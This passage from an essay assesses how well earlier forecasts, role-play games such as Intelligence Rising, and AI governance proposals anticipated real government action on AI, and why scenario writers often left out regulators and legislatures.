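Dated forecasts that are publicly graded are better evidence. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has made 69 since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, it forecast that within a year an elected politician in Britain, the United States or the EU would back a proposal to regulate AGI labs like biosafety labs. In September 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license developers of advanced AI. Biosafety rules also restrict who may do dangerous work, so the forecast was close, but whether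 it came true depends on how literally one takes the comparison with biosafety labs.

### What happened when people played the governments

Researchers at Cambridge and Oxford developed Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI that took its first structured form in 2019. The players choose what governments do, so no single author decides the outcome. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) recommends role-play for exploring plausible futures, finding critical decision points, and teaching.

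In the standard version, four teams play two governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, from treaties to cyberattacks, and decides which AI research to pursue. Teams commit to their moves before learning what the others have chosen, and they can keep some moves secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. If a team builds AI that could change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, a dice roll usually helps determine whether it is safe.

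Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Several concern how states behaved:

- Governments were slow, and mostly reacted to problems that companies had already caused.
- American elections disrupted long-term plans, and a transfer of power to the right could set back AI policy.
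- Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority internally.
- American companies and leaders often disagreed about autonomous weapons, then reached a deal over policy or resources.
- Governments that took strong action on safety early sometimes moved on to other goals.

They applied the last of these lessons to real governments. In October 2024 they warned that the attention American, British and European officials had paid to AI risk since ChatGPT might not last, and that perhaps only a warning shot would bring it back. Trump revoked Biden's order three months later. Of the texts considered here, this is the clearest warning that early action might fade. The prediction was not difficult by then, since Trump had already promised to revoke the order, but the games had begun in 2020. Official attention did return in 2026, prompted by Mythos rather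 than an accident.

The players' quarrels over weapons resemble Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The players also made deals, as OpenAI did when, according to FutureSearch, it accepted terms that Anthropic had refused. But the players eventually agreed, while Anthropic's dispute ended in court.

These findings are weaker evidence than 43 games might suggest. The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, which means the governments' slowness is partly a result of the rules. The lessons come from the recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game and decided what happened in it. They filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. At least 39 games included AI experts. The list of groups that played includes AI companies, insurers, think tanks and universities, but has no category for governments.

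The AI Futures Project has run a different exercise more than 30 times. It starts at the point in the *AI 2027* story, April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. In some runs the governments are "asleep at the wheel" and cede power to the leading company. The organisers chose that starting date partly because they thought major government intervention was unlikely before someone had built an automated research engineer.

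This political forecast is unusually clear, and events in June 2026 seriously tested it. The Trump administration's restrictions led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from public access. An automated research engineer probably did not exist yet. A month earlier, according to Apolo, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Full automation is a somewhat higher bar, but his estimate suggests that people were still doing much of the work. If forcing a leading company to withdraw its products counts as major intervention, such intervention came earlier than the project expected. A defender of the forecast could reply that the dispute lasted only weeks, and that "unlikely" leaves room for exceptions.

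### Proposals that came close, and why

Clark had co-written one of the proposals that most resemble what governments later did, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021). It proposed that governments measure AI systems continuously, with their own technical staff, instead of calling in experts now and then. Governments would test products for bias and reliability, follow progress on standard benchmarks, and estimate how much computing power and money developers were using. The results could also give early warning of dangerous abilities.

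The safety institutes have much in common with this plan, including public employees who can test AI models themselves. Some of the resemblance comes from earlier government testing. In 2019 NIST, which later housed the American institute, tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems for differences between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark were asking governments to do this kind of testing regularly and for more kinds of AI.

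Their plan was also more modest than what followed. They said in a footnote that governments should see only what an ordinary customer could see, whereas the institutes needed companies to share models that no customer could buy yet. Whittlestone and Clark therefore foresaw the need for public testing, but not that it would depend on companies' goodwill.

Whittlestone and Clark also predicted what would happen if governments did not adopt their plan. The fairest period for testing that prediction is from August 2021 to November 2023, when the first institutes were founded.

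| Prediction if governments did not monitor AI | What happened by November 2023 |
|---|---|
| Companies would release harmful technology that governments lacked the tools to deal with | Too vague to score; Italy's privacy regulator did have a tool |
| New products would surprise policymakers and lead to hurried, poorly informed laws | Half right: ChatGPT surprised many of them, but few passed laws in a hurry |
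| Companies would probably fund their own measurement schemes, to suit commercial interests | Partly borne out: four leading developers founded a safety forum in July 2023 |

That October, the forum's members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a fund of more than $10 million for research on testing models. It is debatable whether the fund served narrow commercial interests, since charities also contributed.

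Five years after the proposal, governments still lacked much of the information it was meant to supply. The paper *The Closing Window* (August 2026) recommends that developers at least be required to report their models' capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and that the law protect employees who speak out. California already required some of this, but the federal government did not.

In September 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, went further in an analysis of what he called the deployment problem, the question of what an AI company should do if it were close to building transformative AI and others might soon build a dangerous version. He imagined an organisation called IAIA that would track the most advanced projects and act to censure or shut down dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to an international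 agency backed by a treaty.

Safety institutes and nonprofits such as METR have taken on only the first half of that job. Karnofsky assumed that IAIA existed in order to work out what it should do. He did not forecast its creation, so the analysis cannot be scored as a prediction.

In October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT was released, the research group Rethink Priorities asked people who knew the field of AI governance how they would feel about funding for 53 possible goals. The 107 replies show what these specialists wanted, but not what they thought governments would do.

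Some of the specialists gained influence over policy, so their wishes could still affect the outcome. In 2022 Clark joined an official committee that advised the White House on AI, and in 2023 Anthropic called for more money for NIST to measure AI systems. Whittlestone went on to lead AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that advises the British government. Christiano, who had written one of the failure stories of 2021, advised Britain's AI taskforce and became head of AI safety at the American institute in April 2024.

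Money may have mattered as well as expertise. Politico reported in December 2023 that the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, had helped to draft the reporting rules in Biden's executive order. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. The resemblance between the proposals and the policies is poor evidence of foresight, because some of the same people and funders were involved in both. The funding doesn't show that Karnofsky's analysis shaped the order, and officials had their own reasons to want information about powerful models.

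China regulated public chatbots in 2023 even though these Western specialists had little influence there, but it did so mainly to control the chatbots' output. The specialists probably made the largest difference by getting other governments to focus on catastrophic risks from the most capable models.

Kokotajlo has since become an adviser too. The AI Futures Project published a plan for managing AI in July 2026 and tentative proposals for American regulation in August, and he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. If Congress adopts any of those ideas, the group's next forecasts about government will be harder to judge, because the group will have helped to bring about what it predicts.

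### Why the stories left so much out

Scenarios feature presidents more often than committees, perhaps because a story with few characters is easier to follow. *AI 2027* shows some of this pressure to be readable, since the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the forecasters' content to make it engaging.

But the designers of Intelligence Rising had a better reason to include few actors. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that early versions had teams that neither developed advanced AI nor directly governed its developers, but these teams had little to do and rarely changed the outcome. Leaving them out is reasonable for a race between two countries, but it excludes the EU, which governs few frontier developers and still wrote rules for nearly all of them. A need to limit the number of actors also can't explain the gaps in *What 2026 looks like*, which describes a Mormon-led internet with its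 own payment system but doesn't include any regulators.

Another explanation is that the authors understood technology better than they understood legislatures. The grading of the 2021 story fits this, since its technical claims did better. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had made his technical predictions by asking what the obvious next step was for existing technology. The next step in politics is rarely obvious, because an election can put people who opposed the last step in charge.

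Inexperience only partly explains what the forecasters missed. Kokotajlo had worked on governance at OpenAI before *AI 2027*, and his co-author Thomas Larsen had founded an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy. Professional lawmakers also missed important developments. The European Commission had plenty of legal expertise in April 2021 but still left general-purpose models out of its AI Act proposal.

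Some authors simplified politics on purpose, as Christiano did in his failure story and Armstrong and colleagues did in their race model. Omitting the AI Act shouldn't count against either text. This defence doesn't apply to Kokotajlo's scenarios, because he was trying to be realistic. The AI Futures Project kept government intervention small in the early part of *AI 2027* because it thought a large intervention was unlikely.

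Katja Grace suggested a further reason in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published three weeks after ChatGPT's release. She had found that people who feared AI would kill everyone rarely considered trying to slow it down. Many thought that coordination was hopeless, or that restraint was too radical to discuss. People who think regulation is hopeless have little reason to imagine how a legislature might write it. Grace replied that societies often hold back valuable technologies, such as nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning. Her evidence is informal, drawn from conversations among people she knew, but many of the scenario writers belonged to the same circles.
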